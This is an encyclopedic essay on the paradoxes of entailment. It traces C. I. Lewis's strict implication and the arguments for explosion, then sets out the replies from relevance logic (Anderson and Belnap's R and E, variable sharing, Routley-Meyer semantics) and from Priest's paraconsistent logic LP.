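# Paradoxes of entailment: explosion, strict implication and relevance logic

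## Strict implication and its two paradoxes

Entailment is the relation between premises and a conclusion that follows from them logically. For example, "All dogs are mammals" and "Rex is a dog" together entail "Rex is a mammal". Philosophers disagree about what entailment requires. On one common account, it requires only that the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (1883–1964) built a family of formal systems on that idea, which has two odd consequences. The first is that a contradiction entails every statement, a principle logicians call explosion or *ex falso quodlibet*. The second, the necessary-truth paradox, is that every statement entails every necessary truth, such as "B or not B".

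Both results strike many people as mistakes, because the premise may have nothing to do with the conclusion. For example, "Snow is white and snow is not white" would entail that Napoleon won at Waterloo. C. I. Lewis also found the results odd, but he came to think that anyone who reasons soundly must accept them.

### Material implication and the complaint of 1912

C. I. Lewis started from material implication, the relation used in Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. There, "A implies B" means "either A is false or B is true", so its truth depends only on whether A and B are true or false. In *Implication and the Algebra of Logic* (1912), Lewis drew attention to two theorems about this relation: a false proposition implies any proposition, and any proposition implies a true one. Since Caesar did die, "Caesar did not die" materially implies "the moon is made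 of green cheese". Of any two statements, at least one materially implies the other. For example, either "Swift married Stella" implies that there are other universes, or the existence of other universes implies that Swift married Stella. A logician can assert this without knowing anything about Swift or the universe.

These theorems follow from the definition of material implication, and C. I. Lewis did not call them false. He compared the resulting calculus to a non-Euclidean geometry, consistent but unsuited to practical use, and the use he had in mind was testing hypotheses. We judge a hypothesis by its consequences, but a false hypothesis materially implies every observation, and a true observation follows materially from every hypothesis, so we could not use such consequences to distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones. Reasoning about what would have happened if things had gone differently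 fails in the same way. Lewis wanted a relation that holds between A and B only when one can validly infer B from A.

### The definition and what follows from it

His replacement was strict implication, under which A strictly implies B when it is impossible for A to be true and B false. With ◇ for "it is possible that", this is written ¬◇(A ∧ ¬B). "Caesar did not die" no longer implies "The moon is made of green cheese", because the first could have been true and the second false. However, each of the two paradoxes of strict implication follows from this definition in one line.

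- Explosion: if A is impossible, then "A and not B" is impossible whatever B is, so A strictly implies B.
- The necessary-truth paradox: if B is necessary, then not-B is impossible, so "A and not B" is impossible whatever A is, and A strictly implies B.

Each line relies on the principle that a conjunction is possible only if each of its parts is possible. C. I. Lewis eventually set out five systems of strict implication, S1 to S5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Clarence Irving Lewis*, adding this principle to S1 as an axiom gives S2, the system he preferred. Without the principle, "p and q" could be possible while p was not.

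These paradoxes affect far fewer cases than those of material implication. Neither arises when the premise and conclusion are both contingent, meaning that each could be true and could be false. In *A Survey of Symbolic Logic* (1918), C. I. Lewis challenged anyone who hoped to use his arguments to defend the material theorems to find a false but possible statement that implies everything.

### Arguments that do not use the definition

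A critic can grant all this and blame the definition. C. I. Lewis therefore looked for derivations that never mention possibility and use only steps that people take every day. The best known appeared in 1932 in *Symbolic Logic*, which he wrote with Cooper Harold Langford. Bennett (1969), in *Entailment*, sets it out in five lines, and a late traveller's version runs as follows:

1. The train has left and the train has not left.
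2. The train has left. (From 1, by simplification: "A and B" gives A.)
3. The train has not left. (From 1, by simplification again.)
4. The train has left or Paris is in Italy. (From 2, by addition: A gives "A or B".)
5. Paris is in Italy. (From 3 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism: "A or B" together with not-A gives B.)

If every step is an entailment and entailments chain together, then line 1 entails line 5. Any other statement could replace the one about Paris.

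William of Soissons gave this argument in the twelfth century, and Alexander Neckam, an English scholar born in that century, used it to derive "Socrates is a stone" from "Socrates is a human being and Socrates is not a human being". Opposition to such results also dates from the twelfth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abelard*, Peter Abelard proposed a stricter relation of consequence to avoid them, but an argument by Alberic of Paris defeated the attempt.

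C. I. Lewis had a parallel argument for the necessary-truth paradox. Let p be "it is raining" and q "the shop is open".

1. p
2. (p and q) or (p and not q)
3. p and (q or not q)
4. q or not q

Objections focus on the move from 1 to 2. An opponent will say that it tacitly assumes "q or not q", so the real premise is "p and (q or not q)" and the conclusion is unsurprising. Bennett replies with Lewis Carroll's puzzle about Achilles and the Tortoise. Every valid step rests on some necessary truth, at the least on "if these premises, then this conclusion". If a reasoner had to add each such truth to the premises, the enlarged argument would rest on a further one, and no argument would be complete. So the opponent has to say which necessary truths may stay unstated, and Bennett doubts that anyone can. He also finds it implausible that splitting a case into its two sub-cases is invalid. His reply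 works against a demand that every hidden premise be stated. It has less force against someone with a definite rule for telling good steps from bad, and the relevance logicians Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap already had one that rejects the move from 1 to 2.

The 1918 book contains another argument for explosion, less famous and in one way harder to resist. Its main tool is antilogism, the rule that takes "X and Y imply Z" to "X and not Z imply not Y". The rule describes what people do when a conclusion turns out false: they keep one premise and blame the other. All whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air; hence if all whales are mammals and some whale does not breathe air, then some mammal does not. C. I. Lewis took the idea from Christine Ladd-Franklin's work on the syllogism. Mares and Paoli (2019), in *C.I. Lewis, E.J. Nelson, and the Modern Origins of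 Connexive Logic*, show that his derivation shrinks to three lines:

1. "q and not p" implies q. (Simplification.)
2. "q and not q" implies not-not-p. (From 1, by antilogism.)
3. "q and not q" implies p. (Double negation.)

This argument does not use disjunction, so objections to addition or disjunctive syllogism do not affect it. Anyone who rejects explosion but keeps simplification and double negation must also reject antilogism.

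In January 1959 C. I. Lewis returned to the paradoxes in an appendix to the second edition of Lewis and Langford's *Symbolic Logic*. He called them "unavoidable consequences of indispensable rules of inference" and offered an explanation of why they bother people. He thought the word "deducible" suggests something about what a reasonable person ought to conclude. It is futile to draw conclusions from a premise that nobody could rationally assert, and gratuitous to derive from a premise what one could know without any premise. In his view, both complaints are about whether an inference is worth making, not whether it is valid.

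### Refusing a step

The 1932 argument relies on simplification, addition, disjunctive syllogism and transitivity (if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C). Anyone who rejects explosion has to reject at least one of these principles. The most developed responses are Anderson and Belnap's relevance logic and the paraconsistent logic of Graham Priest, who holds that some contradictions are true. Disjunctive syllogism is invalid in both. Other philosophers have instead rejected simplification, addition or transitivity.

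Another, blunter way out is to deny that impossible propositions entail anything, as Peter Strawson and Stephan Körner did in the 1940s. Bennett's objection seems decisive. People often discover that premises are inconsistent by deriving a contradiction from them, which they could not do if inconsistent premises had no consequences. Strawson could say that such premises only "quasi-entail" their consequences, but that would be the same relation under a different name.

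Everett Nelson, a doctoral student of C. I. Lewis at Harvard, rejected simplification, the principle that "p and q" always entails p. He took "p and q" to express the joint force of its two parts, and argued in 1930 that if q contributes nothing to the conclusion, p entails p but "p and q" does not. Lewis replied in 1959 that a ban on surplus content in the premises would rule out the syllogism, whose premises always contain more than its conclusion. Mares and Paoli think this objection misses Nelson's point, because he required every premise to contribute to the conclusion, but did not require the conclusion to preserve all the premises' information.

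Bennett's better reply is that whenever S entails P, S is equivalent to "P, and not both P and not-S". For instance, "this is red" is equivalent to "this is coloured, and it is not both coloured and not red". So every ordinary entailment can be rewritten as a simplification, and rejecting simplification means rejecting them all. If Nelson restricted his ban to sentences that contain the word "and", validity would depend on wording, because "x is a square" would entail "x is a rectangle" but "x is a rectangle and x is equilateral" would not. The restricted ban would also fail to block explosion, since "my scarf is a triangular square" contains no "and" and would still entail everything. Bennett admits that Nelson could deny the equivalence, but Nelson would then have to explain when two statements are equivalent, and he never did. By 1936 Nelson was wavering. He told the editors of *Mind*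 that he still rejected explosion but thought one could avoid it without giving up simplification.

**Addition.** William Parry, another of the Harvard students, proposed that A implies B only if every sentence letter in B already occurs in A. This blocks the step from "the train has left" to "the train has left or Paris is in Italy", because the premise does not contain the sentence about Paris. C. I. Lewis had also blamed addition, in 1912, arguing that "either A or B" often means that if A were false, B would have to be true. From "today is Monday" it does not follow that if today were not Monday, the corn crop would fail. But the 1932 argument needs only the weaker "or", which means that at least one of the two is true, and addition is hard to fault on that reading. MacFarlane (2016), in *Relevance Logic*, asks what could be more relevant to "P or Q" than P. He adds that Parry's condition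 rules out ordinary definitions, since someone who defines "spouse" as "husband or wife" can no longer count "all husbands are spouses" as true by definition.

Bennett argues that anyone who accepts either addition or simplification must accept the other, since each follows from the other by contraposition, the rule that takes "A entails B" to "not-B entails not-A". He knew of no opponent who had challenged that rule. But it fails under Parry's condition: "p and q" implies p, but not-p does not imply "not both p and q", which contains a new letter. Parry can therefore escape this argument, but only by giving up contraposition. Bennett's other point, that the weakening step need not contain an "or", is harder for Parry to answer. From "my scarf is a triangular square" it follows that the scarf is square, and hence rectangular. It also follows that the scarf is triangular, and hence not square.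 Since it is rectangular but not square, it is oblong.

Bennett tells a story in reply to those who call the whole argument a trick. A jealous man asks Helen what Mary did last night. Helen, who believes that Mary went out with a woman, says, "Mary went out with someone." He then asks Jane whether Mary went out with a woman. Jane, who believes that Mary stayed at home, says no. He concludes that Mary went out with a man (the story leaves children aside). Helen's belief contradicts Jane's answer, and the man reaches a conclusion that neither woman believes, though nobody has made a logical mistake.

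The conclusion here is at least about Mary's evening, so a defender of relevance might accept the example and still reject explosion in general. Bennett therefore tells a second story. An oracle has said, "There will be rain this month or the King will die." A tribesman believes that rain will ruin the harvest, that a ruined harvest will anger the sky god, and that the god will not be angry if he sacrifices a goat. He sacrifices the goat, and then it rains. He reasons that the oracle spoke truly and so, given his beliefs about rain, either the god will be angry or the King will die. Since he believes he has placated the god, he concludes that the King will die. His inconsistent beliefs have led him by natural steps to a conclusion about something unrelated. The story supports Bennett's claim that the steps are ordinary. It also shows why people distrust the result, since the tribesman has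 learned nothing about the King and would do better to reconsider his belief that sacrificing a goat prevents the god's anger.

In the late 1950s, Timothy Smiley worked out an account of entailment that is not always transitive, so A can entail B and B can entail C without A entailing C. As Smith (2009) presents the definition in *Entailment, with nods to Lewy and Smiley*, premises entail a conclusion when the argument is an instance of a classically valid pattern whose premises are consistent and whose conclusion is not a tautology (a statement true in virtue of its form alone). "P and not P, so not P" meets this definition because it is an instance of "P and Q, so Q". Every step of the 1932 argument also meets it, but "P and not P, so Q" does not, because it is not an instance of any valid pattern with consistent premises.

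The best reason for taking this seriously is a puzzle of Casimir Lewy's that does not involve disjunctive syllogism, and so is not solved by giving that rule up. Suppose that Romans use certain sounds to say that two and two is four. That fact, together with the truth that two and two is four, entails that Romans use those sounds to say something true. Since the arithmetic is necessary, it seems harmless to drop it from the premises and leave only the fact about Roman speech. But if Romans use the sounds to say that two and two is four, and what they say is true, then two and two is four. Chained together, these steps imply that a fact about Roman speech entails a truth of arithmetic. Under a natural extension of Smiley's definition to all logical necessities, each step holds but the steps cannot be chained.

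Smiley's relation has awkward features, though. P does not entail "Q or not Q", yet it does entail "P and (Q or not Q)". MacFarlane points out that "(P and not P) or R" entails "Q or R", which looks like explosion with "or R" added to both sides. Anderson and Belnap, who also rejected explosion, objected more generally to giving up transitivity. MacFarlane quotes their verdict: "Any criterion according to which entailment is not transitive, is *ipso facto* wrong." They found it incredible that someone could grant that B follows from A and C from B, and still want a further argument that A entails C.

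As stated, this is more a protest than an argument, but mathematical practice supports it. A mathematician proves a theorem from lemmas and the lemmas from axioms, and concludes that the theorem follows from the axioms. Bennett thinks Smiley has described entailment in a single obvious step, and that entailment proper is a chain of such steps. The practical loss may be small, since Neil Tennant, who developed the approach furthest, proved that in almost every case where a classical proof exists, a relevant one does too. Smiley himself did not recommend the change as an account of ordinary entailment. Bennett reports that the only satisfactory account Smiley could see was "the classical logic, paradoxes and all".

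### Changing the conditional and keeping the logic

A recent proposal, super-strict implication, keeps all four steps and changes only the conditional. Gherardi and Orlandelli (2022) develop it in *Non-Normal Super-Strict Implications*, continuing their earlier work. A super-strictly implies B when A strictly implies B and A is possible. A contradiction is not possible, so it super-strictly implies nothing, and the conditional form of explosion disappears. The necessary-truth paradox disappears only for impossible statements; every possible statement still super-strictly implies every necessary truth. A stronger version removes the rest of the paradox by also requiring that B could be false, but then no premise implies a necessary truth, even in a mathematical proof.

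The conditional also loses some familiar properties. "A implies A" fails when A is impossible, contraposition fails, and "A and B implies A" fails when A and B cannot both be true. Gherardi and Orlandelli accept these losses because they want to add a connective to classical logic without revising it. Explosion therefore remains a valid inference, and a reasoner can still derive any B from A and not-A by the 1932 steps, although the super-strict conditional "if A and not A, then B" is false.

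## Anderson and Belnap's relevance logic

C. I. Lewis required entailment to be necessary, meaning that the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. The American logicians Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap kept this requirement and added that the premise must be relevant to the conclusion. In *Entailment and the disjunctive syllogism* (1981), Belnap claimed "the witness of two thousand years" for both requirements.

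Anderson and Belnap started from a system that the German logician Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1956. Ackermann wanted "A implies B" to express a logical connection between A and B, such as the content of B being part of the content of A, but he never explained the connection much further, as Øgaard (2019) recounts in *Non-Boolean Classical Relevant Logics I*. In 1959 Anderson and Belnap presented a modified system, E (for "entailment"), which lacks Ackermann's rule of disjunctive syllogism. They also tried to make relevance precise, first with a condition on sentence letters and then with a method for tracking premises through a proof.

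### Sharing a letter

Belnap published the condition on letters, known as variable sharing, in 1960. Under this condition, "A implies B" can be a theorem only if A and B share a sentence letter. In propositional logic, only the letters represent subject matter, so two formulas without a common letter have no common content that the logic can represent. Neither "P and not P implies Q" nor "P implies (Q or not Q)" meets the condition.

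Belnap proved that E satisfies variable sharing by using tables with eight values, four of which count as true. Every theorem of E takes one of those four values, whatever values its letters have. If A and B have no letter in common, we can give every letter in A the value +1 and every letter in B the value +2. Then A as a whole gets +1 or −1, B gets +2 or −2, and "A implies B" gets −3. Since −3 does not count as true, "A implies B" is not a theorem.

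Anderson and Belnap considered variable sharing necessary for relevance "but by no means sufficient". For example, "P implies (Q implies P)" has the letter P on both sides, yet it means that if P is true, anything implies it, a result C. I. Lewis complained about in 1912. Variable sharing also doesn't identify the faulty step in his 1932 argument for explosion, because the move from "P and not P" to "(P or Q) and not P" satisfies the condition, and so does the move from there to Q.

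The variable-sharing condition rules out more when combined with modus ponens, the rule that takes A and "A implies B" to B. Standefer, in *Variable-sharing as relevance*, defines a relevant logic as one that satisfies variable sharing and whose theorems are closed under modus ponens and under joining with "and". He shows that no such logic contains every instance of "A implies (B implies A)". Let C be "P implies (Q implies P)" and D be "S implies (T implies S)". If every instance were a theorem, C and "C implies (D implies C)" would both be theorems. Modus ponens would then give "D implies C", whose two sides have no letter in common.

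### Tracking the premises

Anderson and Belnap's other idea was that a proof of "A implies B" must use A. The textbook proof of "P implies (Q implies P)" assumes P, then assumes Q, and then simply repeats P. In their view this proves P *under* the assumption Q but not *from* it. They therefore gave each assumption a number and carried the numbers through the proof. A repeated line keeps its numbers, and a line that follows by modus ponens takes the numbers of both lines it came from. One may conclude "A implies B" only if A's number is among B's, and the conclusion then drops that number. The textbook proof now stops at its fourth line:

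1. P {1} (assumption)
2. Q {2} (assumption)
3. P {1} (repeated from line 1)
4. Q implies P (not allowed, because 2 is not in {1})

An unrestricted rule for "and" could again let an irrelevant premise count as used. One could join P {1} and Q {2} into "P and Q" {1, 2}, then extract P {1, 2} by simplification, where the 2 marks Q as used. Anderson and Belnap therefore allowed two lines to be joined only when they have the same numbers.

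Robert Meyer, himself a leading relevance logician, thought that some of these rules were "cooked" to give the desired theorems. He also argued that the appeal to use is circular, because what counts as using a premise depends on which laws of implication one already accepts. For example, a classical logician who accepts "P implies (Q or not Q)" can use P to derive "Q or not Q" by modus ponens. Øgaard strengthens the objection by proving that classical logic also satisfies a theorem about premise use that Anderson and Belnap had offered as necessary and sufficient for relevance. Standefer (2024), in *Routes to relevance*, concedes that the criterion leads to a relevance logic only if one starts with a demanding idea of use. The numbers make such an idea exact but don't give someone who doesn't share it a reason to accept it.

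### R and E

The numbering rules just described give the system R, the logic of relevant implication. One of its theorems is "P implies ((P implies Q) implies Q)". We prove it by assuming P {1} and "P implies Q" {2}, deriving Q {1, 2}, and then discharging the two assumptions in turn. The rules allow this because both assumptions are used to derive Q.

The theorem causes trouble if "implies" is supposed to mean "entails". Replacing Q with P gives "P implies ((P implies P) implies P)". Anderson and Belnap used "(P implies P) implies P" to define "P is necessary", since whatever follows from a law of logic is necessary. Under that definition, the formula means that if snow is white, then it is necessary that snow is white.

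E blocks the proof with one further restriction. After making a new assumption, a reasoner may bring in earlier lines only if they are implications. P is not an implication, so it cannot be combined with "P implies Q" under the second assumption. Anderson and Belnap therefore regarded E as a logic of relevance and necessity, and R as a logic of relevance alone.

Meyer constructed the system NR by adding a necessity operator to R. Larisa Maksimova found that NR has theorems that E lacks, although one might expect the two systems to be the same. According to Edwin Mares's Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Relevance Logic*, her finding left some relevance logicians unsure which of the two is the logic of entailment.

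### A test for entailment

For statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", R and E agree about what entails what, and there is a mechanical test. MacFarlane sets it out as follows, where an atom is a sentence letter or the negation of one:

1. Rewrite the premise as a disjunction of conjunctions of atoms.
2. Rewrite the conclusion as a conjunction of disjunctions of atoms.
3. Pair each part of the premise with each part of the conclusion. The premise entails the conclusion if and only if the two members of every pair have an atom in common.

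The parts of the premise are the cases it leaves open, and the parts of the conclusion are the claims to be established. Each case must contain something that establishes each of these claims. P and not-P count as different atoms.

Disjunctive syllogism infers Q from "(P or Q) and not P", which becomes "(P and not P) or (Q and not P)". The second case contains Q, but the first contains only P and not-P, so the inference fails the test. The step that fails, from "P and not P" to Q, is explosion.

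The first step of C. I. Lewis's argument for the necessary-truth paradox goes from P to "(P and Q) or (P and not Q)". The premise is already in the right form, and the conclusion becomes a conjunction of four parts: "P or P", "P or not Q", "Q or P" and "Q or not Q". The premise shares an atom with the first three but not with "Q or not Q", which critics said the step assumed without stating it.

Both results depend on distribution, the law that "A and (B or C)" entails "(A and B) or (A and C)", and on the principle that a disjunction entails only what each of its parts entails. Classical logicians accept both principles, so they can agree that disjunctive syllogism and explosion are either both valid or both invalid. Because they take disjunctive syllogism to be plainly valid, they conclude that explosion is valid too.

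### Is disjunctive syllogism invalid?

Anderson and Belnap replied that "or" has two senses, a weak, truth-functional one and one they called intensional. In the intensional sense, which C. I. Lewis had in mind when he blamed addition in 1912, "P or Q" means that if P had been false, Q would have been true. Addition is valid only for the truth-functional sense, and they held that disjunctive syllogism is valid only for the intensional one. The 1932 argument uses both rules, so it depends on using "or" in both senses.

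Bennett agrees that P does not entail the intensional "P or Q". But that is no reason to think that disjunctive syllogism fails for the truth-functional "or", and he found no argument for this in Anderson and Belnap's work. His best guess was that they reasoned from the fact that someone who accepts a merely truth-functional "P or Q" does so because they already accept P or already accept Q. Adding not-P then gives that person a contradiction if they accepted P, and inferring Q gives them nothing new if they accepted Q. But if an inference is invalid because it gives us nothing new, then "P, so P" is also invalid, and Anderson and Belnap accepted that inference as valid.

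Bennett also imagines a speaker who knows that Smith is a US senator and says, "Smith is a US senator or a US representative." A listener finds out that Smith is not a representative and concludes that he is a senator. The listener has clearly reasoned well. But the speaker's only ground for the disjunction was that one half of it was true, so on Anderson and Belnap's account the speaker's "or" should be truth-functional and the listener's intensional. Bennett concludes that the difference lies in people's grounds for a statement, not in its meaning. This is convincing as a point about English, so Anderson and Belnap need a separate reason to reject the truth-functional inference.

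The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood offered an argument that does not rest on the paradoxes. In *Some False Laws of Logic*, published after her death, Plumwood (2023) starts from the idea that a premise entails a conclusion only if it is sufficient for that conclusion. If an argument needs a further premise, even a necessary truth, the reasoner must state it, because the original premise is not sufficient on its own.

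In one of her examples, "There is exactly one emperor of Ethiopia" does not entail "The emperor of Ethiopia keeps giant tortoises in his garden" without the further premise that some emperor of Ethiopia keeps giant tortoises in his garden. If that further premise is true, then either there is not exactly one emperor or the emperor keeps tortoises. A reasoner can use disjunctive syllogism to infer that the emperor keeps tortoises from this disjunction and the premise that there is exactly one emperor, even though the fact that makes the disjunction true is not among the premises.

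The natural reply is that the disjunction is a stated premise, and it does not matter how anyone came to know it. A deduction from something an oracle said can be valid. Plumwood has a better argument, that the premises leave open both "P and not P" and "Q and not P", and the reasoner discards the first case without saying so. A classical logician will say that one may ignore an impossible case. Plumwood answers that this relies on a necessary truth, and that necessary truths need to be stated as much as any other premise.

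In R and E, however, stating the missing premise does not make the inference valid. Adding "not both P and not P" to the premises still leaves "P and not P" among the cases, and Øgaard notes that adding any other theorem of R also fails. So a defender of R or E has to say that the inference has some fault besides an unstated premise. Plumwood was not defending those systems, which she thought still contained other laws that let needed premises be omitted.

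Plumwood also discusses the ancient claim that even dogs use disjunctive syllogism. A dog chasing its prey reaches a fork, finds no scent on one path and runs down the other without sniffing. She objects that the dog's argument is practical, not valid, since the prey might have left the path and crossed the fields. In genuine reasoning by elimination, she adds, people establish the list of alternatives before they know which is true. A merely truth-functional disjunction can only be established from the truth of one of its parts, so using it to prove that part would be circular. Bennett's senator example is awkward for this argument, because the speaker established the disjunction from one of its parts, but the listener learned it from the speaker and did not reason in a circle.

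Øgaard argues that concern for relevance never required giving up the inference from A and "not A or B" to B. He constructs a logic that allows this inference, and therefore also the inference from A and not-A to B, but still satisfies variable sharing. One of its axioms says that A, "not A or B" and "B implies B" together imply B. Since "B implies B" is a law of the logic, it can always be added as a premise. "A and not-A implies B" is still not a theorem. Øgaard admits that the system is rather ad hoc, and he had to weaken some of E's other axioms to make it work. But it does show that variable sharing alone cannot justify rejecting explosion as a rule of inference.

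None of these arguments assumes that disjunctive syllogism ever leads from truth to falsehood. Routley (1984) describes a bolder position, relevantism, on which it sometimes does. This would require "P or Q" and not-P to be true while Q was not, so P and not-P would both have to be true. Belnap, Meyer and J. Michael Dunn had already criticised relevantism.

### Worlds where logic fails

Logicians usually show that an inference is invalid by describing a situation in which the premise holds and the conclusion does not. In the 1970s Richard Routley and Robert Meyer developed a theory of such situations for relevance logic. Some of the situations are inconsistent, so P and not-P can both hold where Q does not, which is a counterexample to explosion. Others are incomplete, so P can hold where neither Q nor not-Q does, which is a counterexample to the necessary-truth paradox.

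A new rule for negation allows both P and not-P to hold at the same world. Routley and Plumwood, who then published as Val Routley, paired each world *a* with another world *a\**. Not-P holds at *a* when P fails at *a\**, so if P also holds at *a*, both P and not-P hold there.

Allowing inconsistent and incomplete worlds is not enough to block "P implies (Q implies Q)". On the usual treatment of strict implication, "A implies B" is true at a world when B is true at every accessible world where A is true. "Q implies Q" is therefore true at every world, so everything implies it. Routley and Meyer instead used a relation between three worlds. "A implies B" is true at *a* when, for all worlds *b* and *c* related to *a*, if A is true at *b*, then B is true at *c*. Since *b* and *c* can differ, Q can be true at *b* but not at *c*, which makes "Q implies Q" fail at *a*. "Q implies Q" is still a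 theorem because theorems only have to hold at special "normal" worlds.

The meaning of the three-place relation is disputed. The essay *If you can't be right, at least be relevant*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as so counterintuitive that it needs a "semantics for the semantics". Mares describes several proposals. In one, *a* is a channel that carries information from *b* to *c*, as cables and satellites carry the news from a London studio to a living room. In another, due to Dunn, the relation holds when *c* contains all the information that results from combining *a* with *b*.

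How one interprets the three-place relation affects which logic one gets. "P implies ((P implies Q) implies Q)", the theorem that separates R from E, holds if the relation's first two terms, *a* and *b*, can always trade places. That is plausible if the relation describes pooling information and the order of pooling does not matter. It is much less plausible if *a* is a channel from *b* to *c*, such as a cable from a studio to a living room, because swapping *a* and *b* would make the studio the channel. Routley and Meyer's theory can therefore model many relevance logics, but it gives no reason to prefer one until someone interprets the relation.

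Priest has proposed a simpler theory without the three-place relation. At his non-normal worlds, implications are true or false at random, as though each world were a story with its own laws of logic. The resulting logics are weak and lack, for instance, the theorem that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

### Several ideas of relevance

Standefer distinguishes five motivations for relevance logic, and they favour different systems:

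| Motivation | "A implies B" holds when | Logics it has supported |
|---|---|---|
| Use | a proof of B really uses A | R, E and other strong systems |
| Sufficiency | A is enough for B in every situation, even an impossible one | weaker systems |
| Meaning containment | the content of A includes that of B | weaker systems |
| Theory construction | any theory that contains A should also contain B | E, and a very weak system called B |
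| Truthmaking | adding whatever exactly makes A true yields something that exactly makes B true | R |

Variable sharing, like most of these motivations, does not single out one logic. Fussner and Tedder (2025), in *Revisiting Interpolation in Relevant Logics*, note that R has exactly two maximal extensions that keep variable sharing. Standefer points out that combining the two destroys the property. He accepts that his definition admits some very odd logics, such as one whose only axiom is "(A implies B) implies (B implies A)". He thinks a broad definition is useful because it makes defenders of a particular system say what they want besides relevance.

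### What classical reasoning survives

R and E keep every classical tautology built from "and", "or" and "not". The weaker systems give up more, including "A or not A".

R and E also keep disjunctive syllogism in a restricted form. If A and "not A or B" are theorems of either system, so is B, although the rule is not valid for premises in general. Anderson had asked whether this was true of E by "a sort of lucky accident", and Meyer and Dunn proved it for both systems in 1969. Anderson and Belnap remained a little dissatisfied because the proof of B that the result guarantees need not be related in any "heartwarming way" to the proofs of A and "not A or B".

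For some logics, it is easy to show that the theorems are closed under disjunctive syllogism. Øgaard and Standefer (2025), in *Failures of γ*, consider consistent logics in which a disjunction is a theorem only if one of its parts is. If A and "not-A or B" are both theorems of such a logic, then either not-A or B must be a theorem. Consistency rules out not-A, so B is a theorem. R lacks this property of disjunctions, so it needed a harder proof. Øgaard and Standefer also show that if the axiom "A, or A implies B" is added to R, variable sharing is preserved but the theorems are no longer closed under disjunctive syllogism.

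The guarantee covers only theorems of logic, and it can fail when someone adds axioms about a particular subject. Meyer built a version of arithmetic on R. For every theorem A of ordinary arithmetic, this system proves "0 is not equal to 0, or A". It also proves that 0 equals 0, so disjunctive syllogism would give A. But as Øgaard reports, Meyer and Harvey Friedman showed that some theorems of ordinary arithmetic are not provable in the relevant version. Relevance logicians who give up the rule therefore lose some theorems of arithmetic, unless they can find other axioms that recover them.

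## Priest's paraconsistent logic

Anderson and Belnap rejected explosion because a contradiction may be irrelevant to the conclusion. Graham Priest rejects it because he thinks some contradictions are true but not every statement is, so explosion would sometimes lead from truth to falsehood.

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it, so R and E are paraconsistent. Dialetheism, which Priest and Routley named in 1981, is the view that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist needs a paraconsistent logic to avoid accepting every statement, but a person can want such a logic without being a dialetheist.

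According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), two earlier paraconsistent logicians had other motives. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published a logic of discussions, in which a statement holds if at least one participant asserts it. When two participants contradict each other, A and not-A both hold, but an unrelated B need not. The single premise "A and not A" still entails everything, because no participant with consistent opinions asserts it. Jaśkowski therefore had to give up inferring "A and B" from A and B separately. The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa wanted to study inconsistent mathematical theories, much as mathematicians study non-Euclidean geometries. In his systems, A and not-A entail everything only with the further premise that A behaves consistently.

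### The liar sentence

Priest's main argument for true contradictions concerns the ancient liar paradox. *In Contradiction* (2006), first published in 1987, relies on a principle called the T-scheme. One instance is "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", and every other sentence has a similar one. Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. L is true if and only if L is not true. (The T-scheme.)
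2. Either L is true or L is not true. (Excluded middle.)
3. If L is true, then L is also not true. (From 1.)
4. If L is not true, then L is also true. (From 1.)
5. L is true and L is not true. (From 2, 3 and 4.)

Most philosophers conclude that one of these steps is mistaken. Priest replies that they must say which one and give a reason to reject it other than that it leads to a contradiction.

A popular diagnosis is that L is neither true nor false. This helps with the simpler sentence "This sentence is false". But if L is neither true nor false, then it is not true, so by line 1 it is true. Some defenders answer that the language containing L cannot express being neither true nor false, and that their own theory belongs to a richer language. Priest objects that they have stated the theory in English, so they have not explained how English avoids the contradiction.

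He also offers a paradox that does not need excluded middle. English has only finitely many noun phrases with fewer than 100 letters, so these phrases name only finitely many whole numbers. There must then be a least whole number not named by a noun phrase with fewer than 100 letters. But this description is itself such a phrase, and it names that number.

These are good reasons to doubt that truth-value gaps solve the problem. A critic can still restrict the T-scheme, or say that the ordinary concept of truth is defective and needs replacing. Priest answers that people use English successfully every day, so an inconsistent language can still be usable. That seems right, but it leaves open whether sentences like L are true contradictions or just cases where the rules for "true" fail.

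Dialetheists have proposed examples outside language too. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), one law recognises a marriage by a ship's captain only if the ship stays in open water throughout the ceremony. Another recognises it even if the ship reaches port before the end. If neither law takes priority, a couple whose ship docks halfway through seem to be both married and not married. This example is less persuasive than the liar, because one can say that the laws conflict without saying that the couple are both married and not married.

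### Three values

Priest presented his logic of paradox, LP, in *The logic of paradox* (1979). Each sentence is true, false, or both, and allowing both is the only change from classical logic. The usual rules for the connectives still apply. Not-A is true if A is false and false if A is true. "A and B" is true if both parts are true and false if at least one is false. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true and false if both are false.

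| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true only | true only | false only | true only | true only |
| true only | both | false only | both | true only |
| true only | false only | false only | false only | true only |
| both | true only | both | both | true only |
| both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false only | both | false only | both |
| false only | true only | true only | false only | true only |
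| false only | both | true only | false only | both |
| false only | false only | true only | false only | false only |

A sentence is *at least true* if it is true only or both. An inference is valid in LP if the conclusion is at least true whenever all the premises are. Suppose that p is both and q is false only. Then not-p is also both, and three classical inferences fail:

- Explosion: p, not-p and "p and not p" are all at least true, but q is not.
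- Disjunctive syllogism: "p or q" is at least true because p is, and not-p is at least true, but q is not.
- Modus ponens for material implication: "p materially implies q" means "not p or q", which is at least true because not-p is. The other premise, p, is also at least true, but q is not.

C. I. Lewis's 1932 argument therefore fails at its last step, disjunctive syllogism. The other principles it uses, simplification, addition and transitivity, are valid in LP. His 1918 argument fails because it relies on antilogism, which is invalid in LP. There, "q and not p" entails q, but "q and not q" does not entail p. Priest does not need Anderson and Belnap's claim that "or" has two senses, since disjunctive syllogism fails for the ordinary truth-functional "or".

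The necessary-truth paradox remains in LP. The sentence "q or not q" is both true and false if q is, and true only otherwise. It is therefore always at least true, so it follows from any premise. This means LP does not guarantee the connection between premise and conclusion that variable sharing requires. LP has the same logical truths as classical logic, including "not both A and not A". Priest accepts that law, although he also accepts some sentences that contradict it.

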